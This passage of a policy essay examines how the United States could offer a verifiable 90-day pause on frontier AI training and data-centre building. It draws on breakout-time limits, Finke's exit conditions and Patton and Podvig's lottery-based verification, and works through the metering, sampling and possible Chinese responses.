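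Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a government recovers by keeping its pledge. It might, for example, place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke the pledge, but the assets would have to be worth more than anything it could gain by breaking it. They expect no single measure to be enough, but think several together might be, since a rival needs only enough reassurance not to attack. They also suggest regular diplomacy so that each new government can renew the pledge.

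A pause in development partly avoids the problem with payments, because a government that wants to dominate its rivals needs its lead, and a pause gives up some of it. But a 90-day halt by a country seven months ahead would not prove much about its intentions.

### Setting limits by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, a proposal circulated to set limits on AI in the same way. Governments would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, and set the limits so that this would take two to three years. A model would count as dangerous if it could fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack.

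The target breakout time is long because the estimate could be badly wrong. Slow institutions may still have time to respond if governments aim for three years and actually get one, but probably not if governments aim for one year and get only four months. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by allowing each developer fewer chips. A weaker model with twice as many chips might give the same breakout time as a stronger one. Governments could also tighten the limits if someone leaked a better training method.

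This fits the logic of detection lag well, but by the proposal's own estimates the target would be hard to reach. Those estimates have fully automated AI research arriving in only one to two years at the current pace. The best models with published weights are six to eight months behind the leaders, and nobody can recall them. Destroying the leaders' weights would therefore delay fully automated research by only about six to eight months, to roughly 18 to 32 months from now. Governments would have to restrict chips as well to be confident of two years.

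Destroying weights is irreversible, so it does not suit a government that wants to try restraint for a few months. A political commitment is reversible even when it includes inspections. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, although that deal had far more inspection than the 1991 initiatives.

### Making an exit slower and more visible

A government can build some of a treaty's discipline into its own pledge, starting with an end date and conditions for relaxing the limit. Finke studies both. He imagines a cap on training compute that rises when the parties meet a set condition, and grades the possible conditions. He cares most about whether a condition tracks the real danger, then how much freedom it leaves governments, then whether they can verify it, and last about precedent. The table gives some of his grades.

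| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the danger | Leaves governments free | Can be verified | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | Medium | High | Developers can prepare to race from that day |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Others may dispute the reason given |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Someone could cause one to keep the cap in place |
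| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | It needs unprecedented cooperation |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Experts disagree about how much is enough |

A safety test can also look stricter than it is. Finke describes a test in which well-rewarded testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

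He therefore recommends an agreement that would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't accept those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave early because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

The notice period is four months because Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could get enough chips to train at the limit and start building a data centre for them. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months to build, but developers have completed one frontier data centre in about four. A longer notice period could leave the members bound while the outsider caught up. Four months' notice is fairly short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of the 86 that Finke cites.

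Finke chose the notice period mainly to protect the country that wants to leave. A rival that has also stopped training needs much less warning, since it could restart its own runs within weeks. It would need more warning if it had stopped building data centres.

A pledge also needs evidence that its maker can't easily fake or quietly stop supplying. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) explains how a state could prove its compliance without inspectors. The state would define a clear obligation, publish a procedure for showing that it was meeting that obligation, and rely on tools open to everyone, such as commercial satellites. This would have helped in 1991. Because US military planning is so open, Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships, but they are less confident about Russia.

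They give the example of a state with 300 missile silos that promises to load no more than 100. The state secretly lists the 200 empty silos and publishes a digital fingerprint of each entry. The fingerprints keep the entries hidden but prevent the state from changing them later. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, selects an entry. The state then reveals which silo it is and opens it for satellites to photograph. If the state had loaded 150 missiles, a quarter of the entries would be false, and four draws over two years would have a 68 percent chance of exposing at least one.

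Patton and Podvig would choose which silo to inspect one day ahead, which leaves too little time to remove a missile. A day's notice would not work for AI, because a data centre can stop training within minutes. Inspectors under a similar scheme would have to sample records of the data centre's past activity.

| Device | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry and renewal dates | A limit can lapse without anyone breaking a promise | Developers know when to be ready |
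| Notice period | The rival has time to resume its own work | No law enforces it |
| Published baseline | Others can measure change, as they could not after 1991 | It may leave out hidden sites |
| Regular progress reports | A missing report is an early warning | The reporting side chooses what to include |
| Small matched steps | One breach does limited damage | A rival may behave well only while the stakes are low |
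| Conversion into a treaty | It adds agreed definitions, inspections and exit terms | It may take years |

These devices have a price, because an expiry date that makes the first step safer also makes it less convincing to a rival.

### A 90-day limit, step by step

Suppose the United States announces on 1 March 2027 that, until 29 May, American developers will not train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP and nobody will start building a data centre above 100 MW. This example makes the large assumption that the companies have lawfully agreed to the limits or that a statute requires them to comply.

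Washington sends Beijing the text privately a week before making it public. Tong Zhao, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, writes that Moscow told Washington about its 1985 test halt only a day before announcing it, and that many American strategists dismissed the halt as propaganda.

The United States asks China to adopt the same two limits by day 30 and to publish the same evidence. Each country's evidence would consist of:

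- a list on the first day of every data centre above 100 MW, with its location, operator, power capacity and number of chips
- a record from sealed power meters at the ten largest sites, which technicians from a third country would install
- a digital fingerprint of each site's record every evening, so that nobody could alter the record later
- the full records for 30 of the month's 300 site-days, which a public lottery would choose

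A site the size of Horinger would need about 18 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If the run fell within one month, the lottery would pick at least one of those days 86 percent of the time. Kimpson and colleagues' meter missed up to 13 percent of disguised runs over a full day, which reduces the chance of catching the run to about 80 percent. But Colossus 2 could finish the same run in 30 hours, so the lottery would catch it only about a fifth of the time. The largest sites would therefore have to publish every day's record.

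Honest countries would also set off alarms. If the meter wrongly flagged 1 percent of daily records, opening 90 of them over three months would have about a 60 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The two governments should therefore promise to ask for an explanation before accusing each other of cheating.

Either side could leave early on 14 days' notice. Finke's four months would be longer than the pledge itself.

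| China's response by day 90 | What Washington can see | What Washington does | What it has given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: adopts both limits and publishes all the evidence | Good evidence about listed sites, little about hidden ones | Renews both limits for 90 days and proposes talks on a written text | Little, if China has been honest |
| Partial: starts no new data centres but publishes no meter records | Satellites support the building halt, but training is unknown | Renews the building halt and lets the training cap lapse | Up to three months of its lead in training |
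| None | New building sites, and perhaps new models | Lets both limits lapse and says the offer remains open | About three months of a seven-month lead |

The partial response would probably cause the most argument in Washington. Some officials would want to reward the building halt by keeping the training cap too, and others would call the whole response a trick. Renewing only the part that China had visibly matched would follow tit-for-tat and be easy to explain in public.

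A full match would bring a different risk, that China might be cheating at a hidden site. If it were, a second 90 days could reduce a seven-month American lead to about one month. Washington should ask for better evidence at each renewal, starting with visits to a few sites that each side chooses from the other's list. China could reasonably ask to visit sites in Texas and Tennessee.

If China did nothing, American developers would resume on 30 May, as Washington had said they would. Nobody would have broken a promise, and Washington could make the same offer again.
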